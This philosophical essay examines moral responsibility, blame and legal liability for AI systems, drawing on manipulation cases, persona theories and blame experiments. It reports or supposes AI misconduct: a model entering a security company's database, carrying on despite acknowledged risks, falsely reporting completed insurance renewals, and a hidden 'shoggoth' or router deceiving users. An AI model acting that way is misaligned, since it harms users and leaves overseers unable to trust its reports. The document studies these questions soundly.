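Fine-tuning a model that already behaves well is more like another of Mele's cases. Sweet Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people alive. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a murderer, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Many people wouldn't hold her responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe a variant in which a freak electromagnetic storm changes Natalie's values in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the excuse doesn't require a manipulator, and it might cover a model whose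 developers didn't know how their data would change it.

Mele's strongest cases, however, involve people who worked to become kind. *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (Mele, 2025) considers a less clear case. Mickey, a nice little boy only just old enough to be responsible for anything, is given a rascal's values overnight by manipulators. McKenna thinks that any small child's values are dumb luck, so it doesn't matter how Mickey got his. Mele still thinks blaming Mickey would be unfair, since he had learned a little from the results of his own behaviour and would probably not have been nasty without the manipulation. GPT-4o presumably did even less to shape its own good behaviour, unless learning from scored attempts counts. The swap therefore gives it a weaker excuse than Mickey's, and a much weaker one than Sally's.

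### Taking responsibility for oneself

Fischer and Ravizza address manipulation by requiring that the mechanism behind an act be the agent's own. As Mele explains their view, an agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, the agent must see that its choices affect the world, see itself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base both beliefs on its evidence in an appropriate way. A girl who breaks her brother's kite and finds that he is furious with her gains evidence for both beliefs.

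Language models often say that a mistake was theirs and that the user has every right to be annoyed. But they learned to say this largely from text about other people's mistakes and from training that favours graceful admissions. Reinforcement learning is closer to the girl's experience, because what the model does affects what happens to it next. But a developer could also train a model to insist, just as readily, that nobody can fairly resent it. Probably neither belief would rest on the model's evidence about itself.

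Mele questions whether the history is needed. He imagines "minutelings", human bodies that scientists keep unconscious while growing them for years, then give a copy of a normal person's psychology, including false memories. A minuteling lives for a minute at most. Mele says he doesn't know whether a minuteling that has to make a moral decision in that minute is responsible for what it decides. He requires only that an agent *lack* a certain kind of history, such as Sally's. Fischer, in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), argues that a responsible agent must *have* a history of the right kind.

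A fresh conversation with a language model is like a minuteling, in that it begins with a full set of habits and opinions that it didn't acquire during the conversation. Fischer's requirement therefore probably rules it out, though Mele's probably doesn't. Harry Frankfurt rejects historical requirements. In his view, someone who wholeheartedly identifies with a desire is responsible for acting on it, however he came to have it, provided that it fits with the rest of his mind. A model would then need no particular history to be responsible, but a fine-tuned model that turns harmful or harmless because of a few stray characters doesn't seem wholehearted about either disposition.

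### Ruthless whatever the history

Altehenger and colleagues answer Hakli and Mäkelä directly with the example of Travis, a murderous taxi driver. Travis may have had a dreadful upbringing, or evil neuroscientists may have tampered with him. This may make it unfair to punish him, but it doesn't make him any less ruthless. In the same way, they argue, the self-driving taxi Tesber is ruthless if it puts profit before a man's life, whoever gave it that priority.

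The reply works for attributability. It seems to work for answerability too, since someone could ask the altered Sally why she killed her neighbour, and she could give her reasons, whatever their source. The reply doesn't establish accountability, and Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether a bad history makes sanctions unfair.

Even the case for attributability is stronger for Tesber than for Sally, because Tesber never had another character. The day after the change, Sally's friends could reasonably say that the killing wasn't like her. If she was still killing people ten years later, they would have to admit that this was what she was like now. By this standard, a tendency that a model has shown in everything it has done since its release is a better candidate for being its own than one that a customer added last week and could remove by training it on a few hundred examples.

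In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) goes further than Altehenger and colleagues, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. That seems right as far as design is concerned, but an actual model would still need the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant only for the sake of argument.

### The case of Robert Harris

In 1978 Robert Alton Harris abducted two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego because he wanted their car for a bank robbery. He shot them both and then ate the rest of their hamburgers. Gary Watson's "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" retells the story, which hardly anyone can read without indignation, and then turns to Harris's childhood. His father beat him, and his mother came to reject him. His sister remembered him as a small boy who badly wanted affection. By fourteen he was in a federal youth prison,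 where, according to her, other inmates raped him.

At this point most readers still resent Harris, but they also begin to feel sorry for the boy he was, and they can't easily hold the two feelings together. Watson adds that a reader may suspect she would have turned out just as badly in Harris's place, which makes her less comfortable about condemning him. Neither reaction shows that he should be exempt. His childhood helps explain his cruelty, but it doesn't show that he couldn't understand what he was doing. Craig Agule, writing in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*, argues that blame and sympathy are both fitting towards wrongdoers like Harris and that they conflict. He thinks we can learn more from such cases about whether and how to blame people than about what makes someone responsible.

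These reactions don't transfer well to a model. We feel sorry for Harris because he suffered, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning makes a model suffer. Few users will think they would have turned out the same after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A model's history instead gives us someone else to resent, the developer who trained it. Harris's parents bear some blame for what he became, but a developer chooses the model's training data and then sells its services.

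### Can developers blame what they made?

A father who taught his son to cheat at cards is badly placed to blame him for it. Philosophers say that the father lacks *standing* to blame his son. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* sets out three widely recognised conditions for standing. The blamer must have a stake in the matter, must not be a hypocrite, and must not be complicit in the wrong. People who have shown the same fault or taken part in the wrong can still blame others if they have made adequate efforts to put it right.

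Developers have a stake in what their models do, but some would be hypocritical in blaming their models. One example is a company that skipped safety checks to meet a launch date and then complained that its model cut corners.

A developer's complicity depends largely on what it knew. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on insecure code today can read what happened to earlier models trained that way, and would be blaming the model for turning out as they had reason to expect. Anthropic, by contrast, looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Contributing to a fault unknowingly isn't normally complicity. A driving instructor isn't complicit when a former pupil speeds, though he might be if he had noticed the habit and passed the pupil anyway. A developer who ignored warning signs might likewise be complicit, but might recover its standing to blame the model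 by retraining it and telling the people who were harmed.

None of this would clear the model. The boy who cheats at cards has still cheated, and the people he cheated can say so. If Mythos 5 is open to blame at all, the security company whose database it entered could blame it even if Anthropic couldn't. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* also argues that challenges to someone's standing are about how to understand the wrong, not about a separate fact about the blamer. That makes good sense here, because someone who tells a developer "but you trained it" is mainly pointing out that part of the wrong was the developer's.

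### The network and the character

So far "the model" has meant a single thing, but under a theory Anthropic researchers proposed in February 2026, it covers at least two. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the personas it learned in pre-training to the author's characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mainly talk to. Developers also use the theory to decide how to train models.

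Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel. On this view it is reasonable to say "Claude is reckless", but that doesn't yet make it reasonable to resent Claude. An audience may hate Iago for his malice, but nobody expects him to make amends. Unlike Iago, the Assistant can cause real harm, because computers carry out its lines as commands, but this doesn't settle whether there is anyone there to resent.

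It also matters whether all the goal-seeking behaviour comes from the character. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs a simulation. It no more manipulates the Assistant for its own ends than the laws of physics manipulate us.
- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
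- On the *router* view, a simple mechanism learned in training chooses which character to bring out, and can pursue a goal that none of them has.
- On the *actor* view, another human-like character is playing the Assistant, and may distort the part to suit itself.

Each possibility puts the blame somewhere different. If an actor playing Macbeth really stabs a colleague, we blame the actor, and a shoggoth would likewise be to blame if it could be blamed for anything. The router is the strangest case. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to have Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the user is misled even though neither character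 has lied, because Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice wasn't the one answering.

The evidence doesn't decide between these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. A hidden agent with plans of its own would presumably have done something more purposeful. But some of the Assistant's preferences show up where the Assistant isn't speaking. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was tossing a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across fifty versions of the test, the same network before its later training typically treated heads and tails as about equally likely. Marks and colleagues say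 the difference could come from either a shoggoth with similar preferences or the Assistant's traits carrying over into other text.

Meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings interfere with the network's portrayal of the Assistant rather than change the Assistant's character, much as a novelist's characters might behave oddly if the novelist were drunk. If so, the Assistant has an excuse for what it does under their influence. But if we attribute all good behaviour to the character and all bad behaviour to a faulty portrayal, no evidence could count against the character. Marks and colleagues would need an independent way to tell the two apart.

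### Four things to blame

Someone who blames Mythos 5 might mean the weights, the persona, a single conversation, or the product that the company sells. We normally expect a wrongdoer to last long enough to answer for the wrong, remember it, and be able to do something about it.

| What we might blame | Continuity | Memory of the harm | Ability to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same until someone retrains them; exact copies can run anywhere | None | None until someone runs them |
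| One conversation | Lasts minutes or days | Its own transcript | Can help to repair damage while it lasts |
| Persona | Recurs across conversations and perhaps across versions | None, unless someone supplies a record | Only through a particular conversation |
| Deployed product | Keeps its name while its parts change | Company logs and sometimes saved notes | Repairs and refunds, which the company provides |

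A model's disposition is stored in its weights, but the harm happens in a conversation, and usually only the company can compensate for it. With a human wrongdoer, the same person has the disposition, does the harm and can compensate for it, so we rarely have to ask whom we are angry with.

The persona is probably what most people mean by "Claude", and if Marks and colleagues are right, it is the best candidate for having a character. But a persona is like a part in a play, which different actors can perform on the same night. If the actor playing Hamlet in Leeds really wounds the actor playing Polonius, the one playing Hamlet in York is not to blame. A single conversation is a better candidate for having done something, though it may be over before anybody notices the damage. Blaming the product avoids both problems only because there is a company behind it, and then it is hard to say what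 the model adds.

With better memory, a single long-running agent that recorded its actions and controlled some money could pass all three tests, at least until someone copied it.

### One model and a thousand users

A firm that sells a coding assistant might fine-tune the model on 6,000 examples without noticing that most of them contain security holes. The model would then be misaligned, but if it hadn't yet answered a customer, neither it nor the firm would owe anyone an apology, and the firm would at most have been careless.

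The firm then supplies copies of the assistant to a thousand users. One of them runs an online shop, and the assistant writes her a payment page with a security flaw. Thieves use the flaw to steal her customers' details that afternoon. The conversation is still open, and she tells the assistant what has happened. If anything other than the firm can owe her an apology, it is this conversation, because it produced the faulty code, has access to the whole exchange, and could help her fix the flaw and write to her customers.

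The other 999 copies have the same weights and tendency, and many may have done the same to their own users. Todd (2018) imagines a goddess creating many Ernies who live identical lives. If one robs his neighbour, they all do, but each has robbed only his own neighbour. Similarly, if the wrongdoer exists only within one conversation, a copy in another conversation has nothing to apologise to the shopkeeper for. But if the wrongdoer is the persona, there is only one, with perhaps hundreds of victims, and any copy could speak for it. How much wrong people think the model has done could depend on which way they count.

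The shopkeeper closes the window, and the next day she pastes the old conversation into a new one. The assistant immediately apologises for the code, though this instance didn't write it and has access to it only because she pasted it in. A new manager can also apologise for what the last one did, but he speaks for a shop that will still be there next week and can give a refund. Unless the firm has authorised the assistant to speak for it, the assistant's apology doesn't commit anyone to anything.

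Finally the firm retrains the model on good code, and most of the harmful answers disappear. The Assistant may have been the same character throughout and improved, like a man who once treated people badly and now treats them well, except that it doesn't remember its harmful answers and did nothing to reform itself. Or the bad data may have replaced the Assistant with a different character, and the good data brought the first one back. In that case the restored Assistant never harmed anyone, and the character that did no longer exists and cannot apologise. Marks and colleagues' theory allows both descriptions, because training changes which traits the network gives the Assistant, and nobody has said how many traits can change before it is a new character.

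If the firm kept the old weights, it could run them again. The revived model would have the harmful disposition that led to the theft, but no memory of the shopkeeper. She would gain little from its apology, and the firm would be running a dangerous program.

The firm has existed throughout. It has the logs, can write to all thousand users, and can pay for the damage. It owes an apology for its own carelessness with the data, and would still owe one if it had deleted every copy of the model.

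## What does blaming an AI do to the people involved?

The shopkeeper may still be furious with the assistant that wrote her faulty payment page, even if only the firm owes her an apology. Her anger might put other shopkeepers on guard or push the firm to fix the problem, or it might distract her from the firm's carelessness. These effects don't depend on whether her anger is fitting.

### What blame is for

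Blame serves several purposes among people, and Altehenger and Menges argue that it can serve most of them when directed at a machine. The exception is retribution, or making the guilty suffer. They doubt that retribution is worthwhile against anyone, and blame probably wouldn't make an AI system suffer anyway.

Much of their argument uses the example of a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who condemns the car is *protesting*, or putting on record that nobody should treat her this way. She is also *signalling* to anyone who hears her that she takes pedestrians' safety seriously, and she may start a *conversation* about what such cars should prioritize. None of this requires the car to understand her. Similarly, people still condemn long-dead American slaveholders because doing so helps the living think about right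 and wrong.

Blame can also help people manage their relationships. T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means changing one's attitude towards them because of the attitude their behaviour shows. An employer whose butler is careless about planning the staff's work may give the planning to somebody else. Altehenger and Menges think a household could respond in the same way to an AI system that began hunting for bargains online and neglecting the staff plan. But this response need not be blame, since people also stop relying on a boiler that keeps breaking down.

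The last function of blame is to change the target's behaviour. A supervisor could read people's complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints itself. Altehenger and Menges expect this to be easier in some ways than changing a person, since a well-made machine wouldn't get defensive and would always act on what it had learned. Claude Mythos 5 often acknowledged a risk and carried on regardless, which makes the second claim doubtful.

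The comparison with slaveholders is less helpful than it seems because slaveholders, unlike the car, could once have understood the complaint against them. But Altehenger and Menges limit their claim to systems with something like beliefs and goals, and the car's priorities do give the pedestrian something to object to.

### Would criticising the developer do as well?

Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. They regard blame as fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and in this paper they don't try to show that AI systems are. Still, if blame can't hurt a machine, it can't be unfair to the machine, and its benefits to everyone else may be enough to justify it. But blaming the machine may draw attention away from a person or company that is at fault.

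They offer three replies to this worry. First, it is sometimes serious enough that we should blame only the company, which their modest claim allows. Second, sometimes nobody but the AI is at fault. Third, the real culprit is sometimes out of reach when a victim needs support. Their example is a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Another diner who angrily tells the robot off shows the neglected customers that he is on their side.

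But he could show them the same thing by complaining to the manager or by telling them that the restaurant has treated them disgracefully. Likewise, a pedestrian who says that no company should sell such a car protests, signals and starts a conversation just as well as one who condemns the car. She also addresses someone who can reply and can change every car of that model. She can still say that the car put speed before her life, because that describes what was wrong with its priorities without blaming the car.

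Blaming the machine has a clearer advantage when nobody knows who is behind it. If an automated account harasses a woman online, she may have no way to find out who runs it, and replying to the account in front of other users may be the only public protest she can make. Blame has this advantage in far fewer cases than Altehenger and Menges's argument might suggest.

Blaming machines could also affect people who had nothing to do with the incident. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, point out that many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. They cite an experiment in which men preferred an apologetic assistant to sound female and interrupted assistants more often than women did. They fear that people who get used to apologies from a female-sounding machine will expect the same of women. Some evidence suggests that how people treat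 robots carries over to how they treat each other, but Stedtler and Leventi say that the effects of blaming robots need more research.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

Altehenger and Menges's second reply, that sometimes nobody else is at fault, relies on the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers and operators can't fully predict or control what they will do, so it seems unfair to hold those people responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, in a passage that Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) quotes as the classic statement. Suppose an autonomous drone bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thought that the more autonomous such a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the officer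 who sent it. He concluded that nobody can hold the drone responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. Leveringhaus, for example, argues that people who use an AI system are responsible for what it causes if they knowingly ran a risk (summarised in Stuart and Kneer 2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*). This seems right in many cases. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's gate open can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible if it bites someone. The gap also shrinks as people learn what these systems tend to do, as they have with models fine-tuned on insecure code.

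A zookeeper whose animal kills someone may be guilty only of carelessness, which is much less serious than murder. Similarly, an AI system might one day do something as terrible as murder after only a small lapse by its developer. The victims' families may then want to see someone suffer for it and find nobody who deserves to suffer that much. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want retribution but there is no proper target for it. He thinks this gap is much harder to fill than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can pay compensation for harm it didn't cause, but nobody can take over another person's guilt.

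Blaming the system closes the responsibility gap only if the system is blameworthy. The retribution gap is partly psychological, so attacking a machine might relieve the desire for revenge. In 2018, the year a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans belonging to another company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres. The attacks may have satisfied the people who carried them out, but they didn't punish anyone responsible for the death. When anger at a machine fades in this way, the gap remains, and there is less pressure to find out whether a person was at fault.

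### How people blame machines

Experiments suggest that people are willing to blame a robot, although many philosophers have assumed they would find this absurd. Stuart and Kneer told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Participants rated the action as equally wrong in all three cases. Jarvis's knowledge of the pollution explained about 22% of the variation in blame, while the type of agent explained only about 4%.

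Participants also seemed to mean it literally when they said the robot knew. When Stuart and Kneer offered alternatives, such as "knew" in scare quotes or "had information", participants were no more inclined to use them for the robot than for the employee.

Comparisons of people and machines that do the same thing give conflicting results. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 259 people in China about a supermarket's vehicle that swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. Participants blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver, with averages of 6.7 and 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference of 0.59 standard deviations is fairly large for this kind of experiment. Two language models also blamed the automated vehicle more, and GPT-4 did so much more strongly, with averages of 6.7 for the vehicle and 3.8 for the driver.

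However, the question about the automated vehicle covered both the driving system and its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been for the company. For four other crashes, Chu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only about the car. In two of them, GPT-4 rated the car as less responsible than a human driver, giving as one reason that developers and operators should share the responsibility. Chu and colleagues also leave open whether harsher judgements of machines are a prejudice. People might reasonably expect an automated vehicle to handle an emergency better than a tired driver.

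Other experiments point the other way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports on a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human driver more than the car when the two shared control and both made mistakes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found something similar with AI agents. People in Britain and the United States judged stories about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants judged that a human contributed more to the harm than an AI that did the same thing.

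### Do people blame anyone else less?

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that treating AI systems as moral agents makes it easier for the people who build them to avoid responsibility. An AI system would be a convenient scapegoat because it can't sue, resign or tell a journalist what happened. At least one company has tried blaming its chatbot in a legal case.

Blaming an AI doesn't have to excuse the company. The usual argument is that blame isn't a fixed quantity for people to share out. If a woman pays a man to burn down her rival's shop, his guilt doesn't reduce hers. But people's attention and patience are limited, so in practice they may blame the company less when they also blame the AI. Experiments could test whether they do.

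In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) told 347 Americans another story about the robot Jarvis. This time, Jarvis knew its fertiliser had a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. A second version also had concepts of pollution and human health and could work out what people were thinking, and a third had something like emotions as well. Participants thought the second and third robots were much more reckless and more blameworthy than the first. Adding emotions made no difference, so participants didn't seem to share Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel.

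Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, ran three studies based on real incidents. In the first, 180 people read about cases such as an AI that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had, then divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. In the second, 163 people read about an AI that had made an unfair decision. Joo described the AI to some of them as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. In the third, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, with details of what the company, the programmer and the AI management team had done.

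Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version the user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts. In another the user asked only for money, and the hacking was the AI's idea.

| Experiment | What varied | How people rated blame | Effect on blame for the AI | Effect on blame for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Stuart | The robot's abilities | Separately, 1 to 7 | Higher for the abler robots | Company's slightly lower, just short of statistical significance |
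| Joo, first study | How much mind people saw in the AI | As shares of 100% | 3.8 percentage points higher for each point of perceived mind | Company's 3.0 percentage points lower |
| Joo, second study | Human details about the AI | Separately, 1 to 7 | About 0.7 points higher | No clear change |
| Joo, third study | Human details about the AI | As shares of 100% | 0.35 standard deviations higher | Company's 0.34 standard deviations lower |
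| Carro and Lagnado | Whether the user or the AI chose to hack | Separately, 0 to 100 | Rose from 47 to 74 | User's fell from 87 to 50 |

Joo's first and third studies give the scapegoating objection only limited support. Participants had to divide up 100% of the responsibility, so anything they added to the AI's share came out of someone else's. The studies show that the company benefited and the programmer did not, but they can't show that people would blame the company less if they could blame everyone as much as they liked. In the second study they could, and there was no clear drop. If anything, they blamed the others slightly more when the AI seemed human. The third study's results are also fragile, because Joo tested for a difference in only one direction, and neither result would have been significant on the usual two-sided test. Even in the first and third studies, people assigned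 more responsibility to the company than to the AI.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to a sophisticated robot. The drop in the company's blame just missed significance, though participants clearly thought it less wrong of the company to use the more sophisticated robots. But participants may simply have been judging the company's own decision, without transferring any blame. Parents who leave a baby with a nine-year-old are more careless than parents who leave it with a trained nanny, even if something goes wrong both times. Similarly, a company that puts a robot with no concept of human health in charge of its fields is more careless than one that chooses a better robot.

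Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment blamed the user less for a similar reason, since asking for money is innocent and ordering a theft isn't. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) likewise found that when drivers and soldiers were less involved in a harm, people blamed them less and others more.

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the story. Participants judged the developer an important cause of the harm, even though the developer acted well before it occurred. With the developer included, they rated the user as less of a cause but did not change their view of the AI. This is evidence that adding one person can reduce the responsibility assigned to another, even when each is rated on a separate scale. But here the developer drew responsibility away from the user, whereas the scapegoating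 objection is that the AI draws it away from the developer.

People also seem to blame the company more readily when they suspect a deliberate choice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative behaviour by chatbots. When a chatbot simulated authority, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When its reasoning was opaque, 13 held the model responsible and 11 the company.

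When an AI makes a decision that its user would otherwise have made, people who put more blame on the AI often put less on the user. There is no good evidence yet that they blame the company less, except in experiments that make them divide a fixed amount of blame. Joo's second study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, so the objection could still be right.

The objection also assumes that the company would get the blame if the AI didn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including one in which criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that ran it, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them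 to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user.

The range is wide partly because it is hard to say what counts as a shift. A juror might give 40% of the fault to the company, 30% to the AI, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the company's share rises to about 57%, the user's to 29% and the victim's to 14%. The victim's share grows even though the juror thinks no worse of the victim. Still, telling people not to blame the AI doesn't ensure that all of the AI's share goes to the company.

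### Invented incidents and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging short stories about events they did not experience. Researchers usually tell participants what the AI knew or decided, but people would argue about that after a real incident. Stuart and Kneer told participants that the robot could "make its own decisions", and asking how much blame it deserves may suggest that it deserves some.

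Some of the blame ratings are also odd. In a third version of Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI decided for itself, after an interaction with the user, that it wanted influence and would hack banks to get it. The user hadn't asked for money, yet the average blame for the user was 49 out of 100, almost the same as when the user had asked. Perhaps some participants chose a number near the middle because they weren't sure. Experiments like these are better at showing whether a change in the story raises or lowers blame than at showing how much people would blame anyone in real life.

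Participants also have nothing to gain from their answers, unlike a manager whose AI has lost a client's files. Joo mentions earlier research in which people who had worked with an AI tended to take credit for good outcomes and blame the AI for bad ones. Bystanders don't have this motive, so experiments on them may underestimate how often people use AI as an excuse.

Real harm might also lead people to blame an AI less. In Stuart and Kneer's study, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when heavy rain diluted it and nobody was hurt. They didn't do this for the employee or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the damage. If so, the AI would be a poor scapegoat in the cases that matter most. The effect was unexpected and only barely significant, so it needs repeating before anyone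 relies on it. If it holds up, training systems on people's complaints could teach them to prefer dangerous gambles, because they would get less blame when those gambles ended badly.

People can blame a machine and its owners at once. Joo recounts that in 2020, Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to decide who should get its first COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, although the list included some administrators and people who worked from home. The leadership apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. At least a hundred residents protested, some with chants of "Algorithm sucks" and signs that read "We don't trust them". Their anger at the algorithm doesn't seem to have made them trust the leadership. But the residents knew who ran their hospital, whereas someone harmed by a chatbot may know only the chatbot's name.

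## How does the answer affect legal liability?

Someone harmed by a chatbot may not know whom to blame, but to get compensation she must at present sue a person or company that can pay, not the chatbot. Courts often make people pay for harm without finding that they behaved badly, and they can do so without deciding whether a model did. How the model tends to behave and what the people behind it knew usually matter more.

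### One loss under four doctrines

Under *negligence*, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they are liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm that a defective product causes. *Vicarious liability* makes one person liable for a wrong that another commits while working for them, as when an employer pays for a crash that its delivery driver caused.

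Suppose a developer sells an assistant that does paperwork for small businesses. Its own tests showed that once in every hundred renewals, the assistant claims to have renewed an insurance policy when it hasn't. The developer released it anyway and told nobody. A caterer asks it to renew her fire insurance, and it tells her that it has. Two months later her kitchen burns down, and she has no cover for a loss of $200,000. (The case is invented, and the law in it is mostly American.)

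In negligence, the caterer would argue that the developer should have checked. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose one false report in 500 leads to a loss like the caterer's, because most businesses never have a fire. The expected loss per renewal is then 0.01 × 0.002 × $200,000, or $4. If confirming each renewal with the insurer costs $2, the developer was negligent not to do it.

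If the developer had reasonably believed that false reports occurred only once in 1,000 renewals, the expected loss would have been 40 cents, and it could have skipped the check. The outcome therefore depends on what the developer knew, and ignorance would help it only if reasonable testing would have missed the problem. Knowingly ignoring a serious risk can also amount to recklessness, for which some courts award extra damages as punishment.

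Strict liability wouldn't help the caterer. It is a collection of specific rules rather than one general principle, as Simons (2009) explains in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. Under the test reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, the activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Renewing insurance doesn't meet that test, and the rule covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't apply whatever the developer knew.

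Product liability usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so the caterer might have no claim there either. But suppose the assistant also falsely reported that it had tested the kitchen's gas detector, and a leak injured her cook. The cook could argue that the assistant was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency they all share looks more like a design defect. The cook would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, perhaps one that independently confirmed each test, would have reduced the risk.

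The developer's knowledge matters here because it makes the risk foreseeable. It matters even more to a claim for failure to warn, since the developer knew about the false reports and kept quiet. But a warning wouldn't have excused a careless design.

Vicarious liability fits the case badly because it requires a wrong by someone the law recognises as a wrongdoer, and software isn't recognised as one. The assistant was also working for the caterer, so if it had lied to one of her suppliers, treating it as an employee would make her liable rather than the developer. The developer is more like an agency that supplies temporary workers. An employer is vicariously liable for a driver's crash whether the driver had a clean record or a drinking problem, and whether or not the employer knew. But if he knew about the drinking, he could also be liable for his own negligence in employing the driver,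 and the developer could face a similar claim.

### Animals with dangerous tendencies

Courts have long dealt with dangerous dispositions in creatures that nobody blames. Under section 23 of the Restatement, an owner who knows, or has reason to know, that an animal has dangerous tendencies "abnormal for the animal's category" is strictly liable for physical harm that results from them. If an owner knows his dog has bitten two visitors, he must pay for a third bite no matter how carefully he kept the dog. But he isn't strictly liable if a visitor trips over the dog while it's asleep, because the harm didn't come from its tendency to bite.

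Lawyers call the knowledge required of the owner *scienter*. The dog needn't understand that biting is wrong or intend any harm. The rule uses the dog's disposition to predict what it will do and to decide who should bear the cost, and blaming the dog would help with neither.

The Washington Court of Appeals' decision in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) shows the limit of the rule. A ram owned by Rodney MacHugh attacked his friend Jay Rhodes, who was 82, breaking five of Rhodes's ribs and putting him in hospital for 16 days. The ram had shown no sign of viciousness, and MacHugh had picked it as the friendliest of three. Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of negligence and argued instead that anyone who keeps a ram should be strictly liable, because everybody knows that rams are dangerous.

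The court disagreed. A bad temper is normal in rams and goes with the virility that makes them useful for breeding. Their owners must take more care than the owners of ewes, but are liable only if they don't.

Section 23 applies only to animals, but a court or legislature could adopt a similar rule for AI. The developer of a model that deceived people far more often than its competitors would then be strictly liable for the deception once it knew of the tendency. A developer whose model was no worse than the rest would only have to take care in proportion to the danger. But if every company's model became more deceptive, deception would become normal for the category, and all the companies would escape strict liability. The court's point about usefulness might limit this problem, because hardly anyone wants an assistant that lies to them, whereas an agent's persistence, like a ram's temper,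 is part of what makes it useful.

An official comment on section 23 suggests that courts might one day treat particular breeds or sexes as dangerous without proof that the owner knew anything about the individual animal. By analogy, a court might treat a model trained on insecure code as dangerous before it misbehaves. A separate rule already makes owners of dangerous wild animals, such as tigers, strictly liable from the start. None of these rules would help the caterer, because the caterer's loss was financial.

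### Risky agents without intentions

Other areas of law do depend on what somebody intended or believed. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model produces the falsehood and has no beliefs or intentions, there may be no such state of mind to prove. Companies could then avoid liability by having software do things they would be liable for if an employee did them.

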